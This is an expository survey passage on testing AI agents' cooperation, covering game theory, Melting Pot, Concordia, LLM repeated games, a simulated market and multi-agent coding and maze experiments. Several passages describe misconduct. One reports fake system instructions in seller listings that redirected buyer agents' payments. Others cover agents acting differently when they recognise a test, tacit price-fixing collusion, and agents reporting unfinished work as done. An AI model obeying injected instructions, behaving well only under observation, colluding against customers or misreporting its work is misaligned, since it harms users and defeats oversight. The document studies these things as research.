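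## Tests of willingness to cooperate when interests differ

Most of the tests described so far give both partners the same reward, so neither can gain at the other's expense. A machine can do very well on such a test and still exploit its partner once their interests diverge.

The prisoner's dilemma is the standard example. Suppose robots from two rival delivery firms meet at a steep ramp, and each can either help push the other's load or save its battery. In *Playing repeated games with large language models* (2025), Akata, Schulz and colleagues used the following payoffs, with A's points first:

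| | B helps | B refuses |
|---|---|---|
| A helps | 8, 8 | 0, 10 |
| A refuses | 10, 0 | 5, 5 |

Two self-interested robots, A and B, meet once, and each can help or refuse. A earns more by refusing, whether B helps (10 instead of 8) or refuses (5 instead of 0). The same holds for B, so both refuse and earn 5 each, although they would have earned 8 each if both had helped. If each robot's reward is instead the pair's total, A gets 16 by helping and 10 by refusing when B helps, and 10 either way when B refuses. The same learning program would now learn to help. A high score with a shared reward therefore shows that a machine can work out what is good for the pair, but not that it will do it at its own expense.

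In a second game from the same study, which game theorists call the Battle of the Sexes, both players want to coordinate but disagree about how. Here the robots have to use the same lane of a corridor, and the left lane suits A while the right lane suits B:

| | B goes left | B goes right |
|---|---|---|
| A goes left | 10, 7 | 0, 0 |
| A goes right | 0, 0 | 7, 10 |

If the robots meet repeatedly, they can take turns and average 8.5 each. A robot that always insists on its own lane earns 10 with a partner that gives way, but nothing with one that does the same.

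### Axelrod's tournaments

Around 1980, Robert Axelrod of the University of Michigan held tournaments in which programs by independent authors played the prisoner's dilemma repeatedly. Repetition lets a program reward or punish its partner's earlier moves. For the first tournament, reported in *Effective Choice in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (1980), Axelrod recruited mainly experts in game theory. The Axelrod library's *Overview of past Tournaments* lists 14 entries, plus a program that moved at random. According to Tesfatsion's *Notes on Axelrod's Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma (IPD) Tournaments* (2003), each program played 200 moves with every other program and with a copy of itself, and Axelrod ran the tournament five times to reduce the effect of chance.

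Tit for tat, a simple program by Anatol Rapoport, won the first tournament. It cooperates on the first move and then copies its partner's previous move. The second tournament drew 62 entries from people who knew the results of the first, and tit for tat won again.

As with the pool in the Evaluate procedure, the choice of entrants affected the ranking. In a small tournament with the payoffs above, 200 moves per match, and three entries (tit for tat, a program that always helps and a program that always refuses), tit for tat wins with 4,195 points, and the program that always refuses gets 4,005. If a second program that always helps enters and the original three stay the same, the program that always refuses can exploit both helpers and beats tit for tat by 6,005 to 5,795. If a second copy of tit for tat enters as well, the two copies win with 7,395 points each, and the program that always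 refuses gets 7,010.

The ranking also depends on what counts as winning. Tit for tat can never outscore its partner in a match, because it refuses only after its partner has. It won by scoring well with many partners. Benítez López (2018) argues that naming a winner requires looking at confrontation, meaning winning at all costs, as well as cooperation. Total points seem the better criterion for someone choosing a robot to work alongside other firms' robots, provided the other entrants resemble those robots.

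A tournament also has to prevent entrants from colluding. Several programs by one author could recognise each other through a code in their opening moves, like the secret codes that Loftin and colleagues describe. One program could then refuse to cooperate while the others cooperated with it, which would earn it nearly 2,000 points per match, compared with 1,600 each for two programs that cooperate with each other.

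### Unfamiliar populations in Melting Pot

Melting Pot extends this kind of test from a two-choice game to simulated worlds in which agents move about, gather resources and get in each other's way. *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* (2021) introduced the first version, which had about 85 test scenarios. *Melting Pot 2.0* (Agapiou, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2022) expanded it to more than 250 scenarios in over 50 worlds. Most of these are mixed-motive tasks, in which players gain from cooperating but have partly conflicting interests.

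Designers can train their agents in a world for as long as they like, but the agents first meet the background population, a set of ready-made players, in the test. In visitor mode, the background players are in the majority, and the test usually measures whether a newcomer can fit in with their conventions. In resident mode, the agents under test are in the majority, and the test measures whether they keep cooperating when a few strangers join.

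In one visitor scenario, four agents that prefer red berries join twelve players that plant green ones. A red berry is worth 2 points to the visitors, and any other berry is worth 1. Berries ripen faster when more plants share their colour, so an all-green field produces three times as many berries as a field with equal numbers of red, green and blue plants. Visitors that eat whatever ripens average 1.33 points per berry in the mixed field and 1 in the green field, but the green field's higher yield more than doubles their income. They therefore gain by going along with the green convention, even though they prefer red.

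Melting Pot's main score is the average reward of the agents under test and excludes the background players' reward. An agent can therefore score high by cooperating well or by taking advantage of trusting background players. Agapiou and colleagues suggest measuring the background players' reward separately to detect harm to them. They didn't add it to the main score because in a purely competitive game all the players' rewards always sum to zero.

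Three learning methods were each tested in a self-interested version and a version trained on the group's average reward, and the self-interested versions did better on average. But in Clean Up, where some players have to do cleaning that benefits everyone, only agents trained on the group's reward did significantly better than random play. So in some tasks, a group reward can produce a willingness to cooperate that self-interested training does not.

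The published scores can also mislead because Agapiou and colleagues rescaled them so that the worst agent in each scenario gets 0 and the best gets 1. In a task called Coins, random play does so badly that every trained agent looks good. Suppose random play earns −100, an agent that never cooperates earns 0 and the best agent earns 5. The uncooperative agent then scores 100/105, or about 0.95. Agapiou and colleagues watched the trained agents play Coins and found that none had learned to cooperate.

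### The Concordia contest

The Concordia contest, held at the 2024 NeurIPS machine-learning conference, applied a similar design to agents that act through language. Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues (2025) report in *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* that 25 teams submitted final agents. Every agent ran on the same small language model, Gemma 2 with 9 billion parameters, so the teams competed only on the surrounding code, such as code for memory and calculations. Another language model acted as game master and decided the outcome of each agent's actions.

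The contest had five kinds of situation. Friends chose a pub, merchants haggled over fruit, villages negotiated an alliance against raiders, workers decided whether to strike, and contestants in a reality show played games such as the prisoner's dilemma. Teams developed their agents on public scenarios, and the organisers then tested the agents on 14 held-out scenarios with different places, times and numbers of players. Most background players offered a chance to cooperate, but some did not, so agents also had to avoid being exploited.

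The average agent scored 0.426 on a scale from 0, the lowest possible score in each scenario, to 1, the highest. Only five agents did significantly better than a simple baseline called the rational agent. Before the contest, the organisers labelled each scenario with the social skills they expected it to require. Scores were 10 to 20 percentage points lower in scenarios labelled as requiring persuasion, negotiation, coordination, following conventions or discouraging antisocial behaviour. Common failures included losing track of the task and making selfish decisions.

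Smith and colleagues ranked the agents mainly by Elo, a rating system from chess that predicts how often one competitor will beat another. The five best submissions and the baseline then played together in a final round. The agent that had led with 1,588 points came last with 1,433, behind the baseline, although three other ranking methods put it fourth. The winner had previously been fourth with 1,564. The two agents' first ratings were close, since a 24-point lead on the usual Elo scale means winning about 53 percent of the time. Still, the former leader's fall below the baseline suggests that success with the organisers' background players was a poor predictor of success with other strong entries.

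The results also reflect the limits of a small model, which sometimes produced irrelevant output. Several participants reported much higher scores on the public scenarios than on the held-out ones. Smith and colleagues suggest that the agents were too closely adapted to the public scenarios. The average of 0.426 is therefore weak evidence about language-model agents in general.

An observer can easily confuse cooperation with being exploited, as one haggling match shows. The seller, Maeve, told the buyer that she had paid two coins for each apple, offered them at one and a half, and then lowered her price to one and a quarter. If she was telling the truth, she was offering to lose three quarters of a coin on every apple. The language model that summarised the match praised her flexibility and cooperative intent.

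### Language models in repeated games

Akata and colleagues tested five language models in simpler games, where such behaviour is easier to interpret. GPT-4, Claude 2, Llama 2 and two older OpenAI models played 1,224 games of ten rounds with each other and with copies of themselves. Each model's score was its total divided by the most it could have earned if its partner had always played in its favour. GPT-4 had the best average. It scored 0.99 in games where both players want the same outcome, 0.87 in games like the prisoner's dilemma and 0.80 in the family of games that includes the Battle of the Sexes.

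The 0.87 score doesn't show that GPT-4 cooperates. With the payoffs above, a player earns the maximum of 10 points a round only by refusing to help while its partner helps. A player that does this every round scores 1, while two partners that always help each other score 0.8.

The researchers also paired the models with fixed strategies, including one that refuses in the first round and helps in the other nine. GPT-4 never helped this partner again after the first refusal. If it helped in round one, it earned 0 + 9 × 10 = 90 points and its partner earned 10. Tit for tat would have earned 74 points for each player, so GPT-4's behaviour raised its own score but greatly lowered the pair's total. This was a sound choice for a selfish player, because both players knew when the game would end and refusing could not lower GPT-4's score against a partner that always came back to help.

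In the Battle of the Sexes, GPT-4's failure to cooperate lowered its own score as well as its partner's. Akata and colleagues gave it a partner that alternated between the two options, starting with the one GPT-4 preferred. GPT-4 kept choosing its preferred option, so the two matched in half of the rounds. Over ten rounds, that gives GPT-4 50 points and its partner 35, whereas taking turns would have given each of them 85. When asked to predict its partner's moves, GPT-4 did so correctly from round five onwards, so it had noticed the pattern but did not act on it.

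Small changes to the instructions improved GPT-4's play. It began to cooperate again after a refusal when told that the other player sometimes makes mistakes. It coordinated better, including with human players, when it had to predict its partner's move before choosing its own. Its behaviour varied much less when only the cover story, the names of the options or their order changed.

GPT-4 had a modest advantage over the other players. Cohen's d, which measures the difference between two averages in standard deviations, was 0.33 in the prisoner's dilemma, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.10 to 0.55. In the Battle of the Sexes it was 0.28, with an interval from 0.07 to 0.50.

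*Playing repeated games with Large Language Models* first appeared in May 2023, and the models it tested are now old. Its results should not be taken to describe the language models of 2026, but its matches against fixed strategies are still useful because anyone can repeat them with a newer model.

*Large language models replicate and predict human cooperation across experiments* (2025) reports that suitably calibrated language models reproduce average human behaviour in such games. This helps in planning experiments with people, but average behaviour reveals little about a particular machine partner. If a population cooperates 60 percent of the time, for example, each member may cooperate in 60 percent of encounters, or 60 percent of the members may always cooperate while the rest never do. The difference matters for a robot that works with the same partner every day, because in the second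 case that partner might never cooperate.

### Buyers and sellers in a simulated market

Microsoft's *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) tests newer models in a setting closer to actual use. It simulates markets in which some agents shop for customers and others sell for restaurants or building contractors. The buying agents search for businesses, ask about prices and services, and pay. The larger market had 100 customers and 300 businesses. The models included GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4 and 4.5, and several smaller open models. The researchers ran each experiment five times.

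A customer gains only if the purchase meets every requirement. The gain is then the value of the order, set at twice the average price, minus the price paid. If the average price of a meal is $20, a suitable meal is worth $40. Paying $18 for it gains the customer $22, while paying $15 for a meal at a restaurant without the required outdoor seating loses $15.

When the market gave each buyer the three best-matching businesses, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came very close to the best possible total gain. They did worse when they had to search for businesses themselves. Increasing the number of search results from 3 to 100 also reduced the customers' total gain, by 4.3 percent with GPT-4o, 44 percent with GPT-5 on its minimal reasoning setting and 65.4 percent with Sonnet 4.

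Bansal and colleagues then let businesses put false awards, invented reviews, warnings about competitors or fake system instructions into their descriptions. Sonnet 4.5 was almost unaffected, but the fake instructions often led GPT-4o and two of the smaller models to send every payment to the dishonest business.

In some conditions, Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4o always accepted the first offer they received. According to the paper's summary, this bias makes responding quickly 10 to 30 times as valuable as quality. The advantage was smaller in at least one case. When hiring contractors, GPT-4.1 chose the first offer 60 percent of the time and the third 13.3 percent of the time, a ratio of 4.5. These percentages would be consistent with 9 and 2 purchases out of 15, too few to measure the ratio precisely. However, all of the models favoured the first offer, so the bias is unlikely to be due to chance.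 Accepting the first offer harms the customer when a better one arrives later, but not when the offers are equal.

The market measures how well an agent protects its own customer, so a buyer that drove honest sellers out of business would still score well. Sonnet 4.5's contrasting results also show that resisting deception and comparing offers well are different skills.

### Helping, resisting exploitation and colluding

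A single cooperation score can merge three properties: helping a cooperative partner, resisting exploitation, and not colluding against third parties. The difference is easiest to see with three fixed strategies and the payoffs from the ramp. Suppose half of an agent's partners always help and half always refuse. Ignoring the first move, the strategies earn the following points per round:

| Strategy | Agent's average points | Points of a partner that always helps | Agent's points with a partner that always refuses | Would two copies keep prices high? |
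|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always help | 4 | 8 | 0 | Yes |
| Always refuse | 7.5 | 0 | 5 | No |
| Tit for tat | 6.5 | 8 | 5 | Yes |

The agent that never helps anyone gets the best average score for itself. Tit for tat is the only one of the three that treats a helpful partner well and protects itself from an unhelpful one.

The last column concerns collusion. If the two players are sellers, "help" could mean keeping the price high and "refuse" could mean undercutting the other seller. Two copies of tit for tat would then keep the price high forever and punish any cut, as in a price-fixing arrangement. Each seller would earn 8 points a round instead of 5. If customers lose 12 points because of the high price, the total for everyone is 16 − 12 = 4 instead of 10. A test that counts only the sellers' points would rate this as excellent cooperation.

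Joint action against an outsider is desirable in some cases and not in others. Concordia's strike scenario rewards workers for acting together to get higher wages from their boss. Many people would approve of that but object if employers agreed to keep wages low, even though the two tasks could have the same payoffs for the agents taking part. Test designers therefore have to decide whose interests count before they call a high score good.

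Tests of helping work best with partners known to be cooperative, and they must count the partner's earnings. Akata and colleagues' matches with fixed strategies allow this, as does Melting Pot's separate measure of the background players' reward. Tests of resistance to exploitation can use partners that always refuse to cooperate, Melting Pot scenarios with uncooperative strangers, or the dishonest businesses in Magentic Marketplace. Axelrod's totals and Concordia's overall ranking combine helping and resistance to exploitation, although results for individual matches or scenarios can partly separate them.

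None of these scores was designed to detect collusion. Bansal and colleagues note that earlier experiments with two agents had found collusion, but their own market was unlikely to reveal it because they generated the businesses' prices independently and the agents did not learn from repeated sales. A suitable test would let the same sellers meet many times, measure how customers fare as well as sellers, and compare prices with those of sellers that cannot observe one another. Higher prices would be a warning sign even if the sellers never exchanged a message, because a seller can play tit for tat just by observing its rival's last price.

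### When an agent recognises the test

All of these results could be misleading if an agent behaves differently when it recognises a test. A language model's training text probably includes many descriptions of the prisoner's dilemma, so the model may recognise the game even when the players are renamed. In *Strategic behavior of large language models and the role of game structure*, GPT-4 played a one-time prisoner's dilemma framed as a story about friends. It reasoned that it could not build a reputation, although the instructions had never mentioned reputation, and it cooperated for the sake of the friendship, so it was evidently responding to more than the payoffs.

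This is evidence that context matters, but it does not prove that GPT-4 recognised the test. A model that does recognise a test might cooperate more because it infers that the tester wants cooperation, or less because it has learned that refusing is the textbook answer.

Recognising tests could greatly raise an agent's score. Suppose an agent recognises 80 percent of test encounters and always cooperates in those, but cooperates only 60 percent of the time when it doesn't suspect a test. It will cooperate in 0.8 × 100 + 0.2 × 60 = 92 percent of test encounters, so the tester will greatly overestimate how often it cooperates in ordinary work.

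One remedy is to mix unannounced trials in with ordinary jobs. The owner of a delivery fleet could arrange for an unfamiliar robot to need help at a ramp, then compare the result with that of an announced trial of the same situation. If a robot helps in 95 of 100 announced trials but only 70 of 100 unannounced ones, the announced result is not a reliable guide to how it behaves in ordinary work. Equal results are weaker evidence that the announced result is reliable, because the robot may have recognised the unannounced trials as tests too.

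Tests are harder for a model to recognize when the setting is more realistic. Magentic Marketplace includes the whole process from search to payment, which is less familiar than a two-by-two payoff table, but its restaurants and customers are still invented. A model could identify it as a test from the odd names or from every customer asking for the same kinds of things.

Records from real use avoid the problem of staging, as long as the agent doesn't behave differently because it knows it is being recorded. But they contain less evidence about willingness than their length suggests. If a robot helped its partners in 1,000 encounters but would have benefited from refusing in only 12 of them, only those 12 tested its willingness. Even if those 12 were independent and typical of later conflicts of interest, helping in all of them would still be compatible with refusing about one time in five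 when refusing would benefit the robot.

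## Experiments that pair language-model agents from different makers

Unlike players of the lever game, agents that share a language can agree on a convention when they meet, for instance by writing "let's both pull the fourth lever". They can also think they have agreed when they haven't, because the same words may mean different things to each of them. The experiments in this section give both agents the same goal, so a conflict of interest, like those in repeated games and simulated markets, cannot explain their failures.

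### Two halves of a maze

Davidson and colleagues tested 32 models from ten makers in their maze experiments. Each maze was a 6 by 6 grid in which about 30 percent of the cells were walls, and the solution took seven to nine steps on average. A model first solved mazes alone with the full map. It then worked alone with two half-hidden maps that together showed everything. Finally, two copies of the model each received one of these half-hidden maps and had to agree on a route by exchanging messages. They could write in any form, but had to use a set phrase to announce that they had finished.

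The researchers ran each condition 100 times per model and stopped conversations after 50 turns. They also ran selected pairs of different models at least 50 times each.

The middle condition separates the difficulty of combining two maps from the difficulty of getting information out of a partner. About a third of the models did significantly worse with two half-maps than with one full map. Nearly all of them did worse again when working with a partner, even though the partner was a copy of the same model.

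A simple program can't score a free conversation, so the model gpt-4.1 read each transcript and extracted the moves that both agents had agreed on. A program then tried this route under many possible coordinate systems and kept the most favourable reading. The main score was

(a − b) / a

where a is the length of the shortest route from start to goal and b is the distance that remained when the pair stopped. A pair that stopped 2 steps short in an 8-step maze scored 0.75. This credit for partial routes can make a pair look better than it is. Two copies of gpt-4.1-mini averaged 0.39 but reached the goal in only 1 percent of their runs. Two copies of gpt-5 averaged 0.99 and succeeded 97 percent of the time.

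The next table shows how often pairs of four popular models from different makers reached the goal. Each row gives the model that opened the conversation.

| Opened by | With grok-3-mini | With Gemini 2.5 Flash | With Claude Sonnet 4 | With GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| grok-3-mini | 82% | 78% | 82% | 69% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 72% | 64% | 75% | 54% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 57% | 54% | 23% | 25% |
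| GPT-4.1 | 49% | 42% | 33% | 23% |

Claude Sonnet 4 succeeded in only 23 percent of runs with its own copy, but in 75 percent when paired with Gemini 2.5 Flash, which went first. A tester who had paired it only with itself would have badly underrated it as a partner. The grading software caused part of the low score, because it could not follow the copies when they sometimes split up to explore the maze separately. In other runs, the copies kept asking each other to confirm a move they had already agreed on.

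A common maker seems to help somewhat, since both stronger models did better with the weaker model from their own maker. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 0.71 when it led Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and 0.58 when it led gpt-4.1-mini. GPT-4.1 scored 0.50 with gpt-4.1-mini and about 0.36 with Flash-Lite. But gpt-4.1-mini did better with Gemini 2.5 Flash than with GPT-4.1, so the partner's skill mattered at least as much as its maker.

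### Misread coordinates

A misunderstanding can be hard to discover from inside a conversation, as it was for the two copies of grok-3 that mixed up rows and columns. The first agent reported that cells (1,2) and (2,1) were both open, but on its map (1,2) was open and (2,1) was hidden. Its partner had a wall at one of these cells and could not see the other.

The first agent had called both cells open, so its report contradicted the partner's map whichever way the partner read the coordinates, and nothing pointed to the notation as the problem. If the first agent had reported only (1,2), the partner would have looked up the wrong cell and found a wall there. A careful agent might have traced that mismatch to the notation.

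A better opening message could have prevented this. In one example, OpenAI's o3 opened the conversation by setting out a complete coordinate system, giving the starting position, asking for the missing cells and proposing the next steps. In the corresponding example, gpt-4.1-mini explained the map's symbols but proposed no coordinate system and did not clearly state where it was.

Davidson and colleagues tested whether such grounding correlates with success more generally. Two language models labelled a sample of conversations from 53 pairings. Each agent earned a point for aligning on the start and goal, one for sharing its map and one for trying to merge the two maps, and the pair earned up to two more for merging them early. The total, out of eight, correlated with the maze score at 0.69. In the researchers' statistical model, planning more than three moves ahead made no significant difference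 to the maze score at a grounding score of zero, but added about 0.24 at the maximum grounding score.

These are correlations, and stronger models tend to be better at both grounding and mazes. The analysis adjusts for strength, but only by using three broad classes into which the researchers themselves sorted the models.

### Who opens the conversation

When o3 opened the conversation with gpt-4.1-mini, the pair scored 0.77 and succeeded 52 percent of the time, compared with 0.62 and 31 percent when gpt-4.1-mini opened. In one conversation that gpt-4.1-mini opened, o3 partly copied its partner's style and planned only a few moves at a time instead of reconstructing the whole map.

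The four popular models follow the same pattern. In all six mixed pairs, the maze score was higher when the model that scored better with a copy of itself spoke first. Several of the differences are small enough to be due to chance, but it would be surprising if chance alone favored the same order in all six pairs.

Davidson and colleagues then intervened directly, using a method they call relay inference. They let o3 talk to a weaker model for two, four, six or eight turns, then replaced o3 with a copy of the weaker model. A single opening message from o3 improved the result substantially, even though o3 had seen only its own half of the map when it wrote the message and so could not have handed over a finished route. In the reverse experiment, two weak models began and o3 later replaced one of them. The longer the weak models had talked, the less o3 could improve the result.

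This is better evidence than the grounding scores, because the researchers changed the speaker themselves. It also suggests that someone who cannot choose the other party's agent could, as a precaution, use a strong model for the opening message, even if a cheaper one does the rest.

Copies of the same model disagreed less often than different models did. The odds ratio was 0.60, so if mixed pairs disagreed in half of their conversations, otherwise similar pairs of copies would disagree in about 38 percent. When copies did disagree, they were as likely as other pairs to argue about strategy or notation instead of facts. Fewer disagreements don't necessarily mean better teamwork, since a weak model may go along with a mistake. In one conversation, Gemini 2.5 Flash wrongly rejected a move proposed by grok-3-mini, but recognised its error after grok-3-mini went over the shared map again and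 asked for agreement.

### How far to trust the maze results

The choice of grader does not explain the gap. When Davidson and colleagues had gpt-4.1 regrade a sample of the paired runs, it largely repeated its verdicts, and adding o3 and Gemini 2.5 Flash as graders changed the average score by only about 0.01. Single verdicts are less certain, since at least one of the three models gave a different verdict on 29 percent of the runs that gpt-4.1 had originally counted as successes, compared with 5 percent of the failures. The software also marked some of gpt-5's correct solutions as failures because it did not recognise coordinates written in the form "r1c2".

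The limit of 50 turns was rarely the problem either, since most conversations ended after 20 to 40 messages.

The instructions are a more serious concern. All of the models received the same ones. Whether playing solo or in pairs, they were told that the game was timed and that they should hurry, but only in the solo version were they also told that they had one attempt and should plan their moves carefully. An agent in a hurry may well skip agreeing on a notation, so some of the gap may reflect the instructions rather than what the models could do. Davidson and colleagues acknowledge that other instructions might have suited particular models better.

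They also conjecture that the gap would be wider in real work than in a toy maze. That could be true of tasks with more to misunderstand, but real work can also include shared file names, documents and tests that make misunderstandings easier to notice.

### Newer models and other shared tasks

In *The Collaboration Tax*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) repeated the comparison with 32 kinds of puzzle and 11 models from seven providers, including gpt-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, and still found a gap. The weakest models lost about half of their solo success when they worked with a copy, while the strongest lost much less. Every model lost the most on spatial tasks, less on questions about relations and the least on constraint puzzles. Because mazes are spatial, maze results may overstate the gap for other kinds of work, contrary to what Davidson and colleagues expected.

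*More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (2026) tested eight models, each in groups of ten copies, on a task where agents lost nothing by helping one another. Success did not track general capability. GPT-5-mini understood when to submit its own work but had a response rate of only 45 percent, because it withheld information that the other agents needed.

Instructions can recover part of the loss. Sun and colleagues told both agents to state only facts they could trace to a source, to ask for missing facts, to write out the combined information before deciding, and to recompute an answer before accepting it. This closed about 38 percent of the gap (95 percent confidence interval, about 24 to 52 percent). In *PARLEY*, Hernandez and Wilson (2026) found a similar benefit with pairs of GPT-4o, an older model. The pairs solved 60.5 percent of split-information puzzles of four kinds, and 70.5 percent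 after the researchers added instructions based on earlier failures. But in both experiments the researchers changed the instructions of both agents, and the maker of one agent usually can't change the instructions of an unfamiliar agent.

Sun and colleagues tested only three combinations of different models, each with the weak gpt-4.1-nano as one partner. Two copies of gpt-4.1-nano scored 0.35 on average. The other scores were as follows:

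| Stronger model | Two copies of it | Mixed pair, stronger model first | Mixed pair, gpt-4.1-nano first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.87 | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| gpt-5 | 0.93 | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0.80 | 0.73 | 0.72 |

Every mixed pair did better than the midpoint between its two members' scores, so the strong model made up for much of its partner's weakness. Letting the strong model open gave no consistent advantage. The averages may hide one in the spatial tasks, but these results don't support a general rule that the stronger model should start. The experiment did not pair two strong models from different makers.

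In *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents*, Hayler, Chirra and colleagues (2026) paired capable models from different makers but gave them no chance to talk first. In their main game, Alice sees a cat or a dog. She can switch a light on or leave it off without losing points, and Bob then guesses the animal from the light. A correct guess earns the pair 10 points and a wrong one loses 10. Alice can instead remove a wall so that Bob sees the animal himself, which uses up 5 points but guarantees the pair a net gain of 5. Either player can also give up for a small reward.

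If Alice and Bob each pick a meaning for the light at random, they match half the time and average zero, so strangers should remove the wall. Gemini 3 Pro, playing Alice, stated that neither meaning was inherently better, but then chose the cat on the grounds that "light on" usually stands for the first option. GPT-5.2, playing Bob, treated the dog as the natural meaning of "light on". Because Gemini 3 Pro always used the same convention, it did well when paired with itself but badly with other models.

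Knowing that their partner was a copy didn't help other models settle on a convention. Playing as Alice, GPT-5.2 removed the wall about 75 percent of the time, but only 5 percent of the time when Hayler and colleagues told it that its partner was an identical model. Once told this, it always switched the light on, whichever animal it saw, so Bob could learn nothing from the light.

Newer models gave mixed results. Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 removed the wall more often when they reasoned for longer, but GPT-5.6 Sol removed it far less often than GPT-5.2. Two much smaller models, Qwen3-14B and OLMo-3-32B-Think, found the safe strategy in the original version of the game. But Qwen3-14B gave up more often when the researchers translated the description into German without changing the payoffs, so even its good play depended on wording that a real partner might not share.

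Hayler and colleagues got the models to choose the safe option consistently by giving them all the same written principles of coordination. As with Other-Play, this works only if the makers adopt a common rule in advance.

### Two programmers and one piece of software

*CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested cooperation in software development, using 652 tasks built from 12 open-source libraries. In each task, two agents had to add different features to their own copies of the same code. The features were compatible but usually affected the same lines. The agents could message each other at any time, and at the end the researchers merged their changes and tested both features. Every model worked only with a copy of itself, so the experiment does not show whether models from different makers can share work well.

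Pairs of GPT-5 agents and pairs of Claude Sonnet 4.5 agents succeeded in about 25 percent of the tasks, roughly half the rate of a single agent that had to add both features. In a smaller trial of 46 tasks, the success rate fell from 68.6 percent with two agents to 30 percent with four.

Letting the agents talk did not significantly increase their success. Messages reduced the number of conflicting edits because the agents could tell each other which lines they were changing, but code can merge cleanly and still not work. In one case, two agents divided up the lines correctly but never discussed which parameter values to use.

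Pairs whose first message contained a plan had conflicts in 29.4 percent of the tasks, compared with 51.5 percent for other pairs. The researchers didn't assign the plans at random, so the pairs that planned may have been better in other ways. Still, the difference appeared at nearly every level of difficulty, and it fits the maze result that a good opening matters.

To find the causes, Khatua and colleagues also read the records of 50 failed attempts. In 42 percent, one agent had clearly described what it was doing, but its partner acted as if it hadn't. In another 32 percent, an agent didn't do what it had promised. For example, one agent promised to add a check at lines 100 to 104 and later reported that it had finished, but the check was missing from the merged code. The remaining 26 percent were mainly breakdowns in communication, such as unanswered questions.

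Changing the instructions helped only slightly here, but it closed over a third of the gap in the study by Sun and colleagues. A likely reason is that partners in a puzzle can check an answer against facts from their conversation, while the programming agents could not see each other's code.

### Teams that one developer designed

Much of the research on failures concerns teams that a single developer assembled, with fixed roles and a fixed order of work. The best-known classification is in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, which Cemri, Pan and colleagues first published in 2025. According to *From LLM Reasoning to Autonomous AI Agents* (2025), an early version examined five software frameworks on 150 tasks with the help of expert annotators and identified 14 types of failure. *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) describes a larger collection of 1,642 records from seven frameworks.

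The 14 types fall into three groups: design flaws, such as an agent ignoring its role; misalignment between agents, such as working at cross purposes; and failures to check the result or recognise when the task is finished. Better role descriptions and a better order of work did not solve the problem. According to *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026), the classification led its creators to conclude that better models would not be enough without sound organisation.

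The first group of failures is different for agents that have never met. The developer of a designed team can change badly chosen roles, but two agents from different makers have no common developer and must settle their roles themselves. The other two groups apply more directly, because an agent can misunderstand an unfamiliar agent or accept its wrong answer just as it can with a teammate.

A team of models from different makers is not necessarily a team of strangers, because researchers may have set in advance how the models work together. *TeamBench* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) divided software tasks among a planner that read the requirements, an executor that changed the code and a verifier that approved the result. It used three models, one each from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, and tested all 27 ways of assigning them to these roles, including those where one model filled several.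 The researchers had fixed the roles and what information each would receive.

Each team attempted each of 25 tasks three times. A team with a Google planner and Anthropic models in the other two roles passed 20 of its 75 runs (26.7 percent), and the all-Anthropic team passed 17 (22.7 percent). This difference could easily be luck, and the ranking of the combinations also changed greatly from one repetition to the next.

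The results show much more clearly that the verifiers were weak. When they gave a verdict on work that failed the automatic tests, they approved it 49 percent of the time. Some approved the work without looking at the evidence, and others just repeated the executor's claim that it had finished. Two agents that have never met could have the same problem if they rely on one to check the other.

### What a short trial conversation can reveal

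A trial conversation is most useful when the tester knows which signs distinguish good pairs from bad ones. Identifying those signs requires comparing failed conversations with successful ones. The taxonomy in *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) is meant to help detect failures early, but it is based only on conversations that ended in a wrong answer. If 60 percent of failed conversations contained an unanswered question, for example, that would be a warning sign only if a smaller share of successful conversations did.

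Sun and colleagues found that successful pairs almost never stated facts that came from neither agent's information, while a substantial share of failed pairs did. Successful pairs were also more likely to write out their combined knowledge before deciding. A tester can look for both signs in a single transcript.

Signs like these predict results only roughly. Sun and colleagues tried to predict how much pairs would lose by working together. They used the identity of the model, the type of task, and simple features such as the length of conversations and the amount of information shared. Their method explained 47.5 percent of the variation on kinds of puzzle left out of the calculation. For a new model, it could rank the results but not predict the size of the loss. The features were averages over many conversations, so a prediction from a single trial would be less reliable.

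The task has to make hidden misunderstandings visible. If the grok-3 maze had started at (1,4) instead of (1,1), the clash of notation would probably have appeared in the first few messages. The tester could also put an error in one agent's map and see whether its partner challenges the error or just agrees. Each agent should open some conversations, since the speaking order may matter.

A few conversations cannot measure subtler differences. With ten conversations in each order, even the large order effect between o3 and gpt-4.1-mini would produce only about five successes in one order and three in the other, and luck could easily reverse that result. Conversation alone also cannot show whether an agent keeps its promises. The programmer that promised a check at lines 100 to 104 would have passed a trial that ended with the promise, so the trial has to include some work, and the tester has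 to inspect the result.

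## Robot competitions and encounters between deployed machines

In most of the experiments described so far, a single research group controlled both partners. In drop-in football games at RoboCup, by contrast, robot teammates have run software from different universities. In *Three years of the RoboCup standard platform league drop-in player competition*, Genter, Laue and Stone (2016) describe the competitions they helped to run from 2013 to 2015, which comprised 38 games and drew 56 entries from 30 organisations. Simulated experiments are far larger, but Genter and colleagues knew of no larger experiment on ad hoc teamwork with physical robots.

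### Five robots with five programmers

The games took place in RoboCup's Standard Platform League, where every team must use the same small humanoid robot, the NAO, without altering it. Differences between players therefore come almost entirely from software. Two sides of five robots play on a 9 by 6 metre field, and the only human input is the referee's signals.

Six teams entered in 2013, when the competition was optional. The league made it compulsory for the next two years, and 23 teams took part in 2014 and 27 in 2015. All ten robots in a game now came from different teams. The organisers announced the line-ups between half an hour and several hours before each match and told the teams not to coordinate in advance. They also stopped assigning a goalkeeper. Instead, the first robot to enter its own penalty area received the goalkeeper's privileges, and if none did, the side played without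 a goalkeeper.

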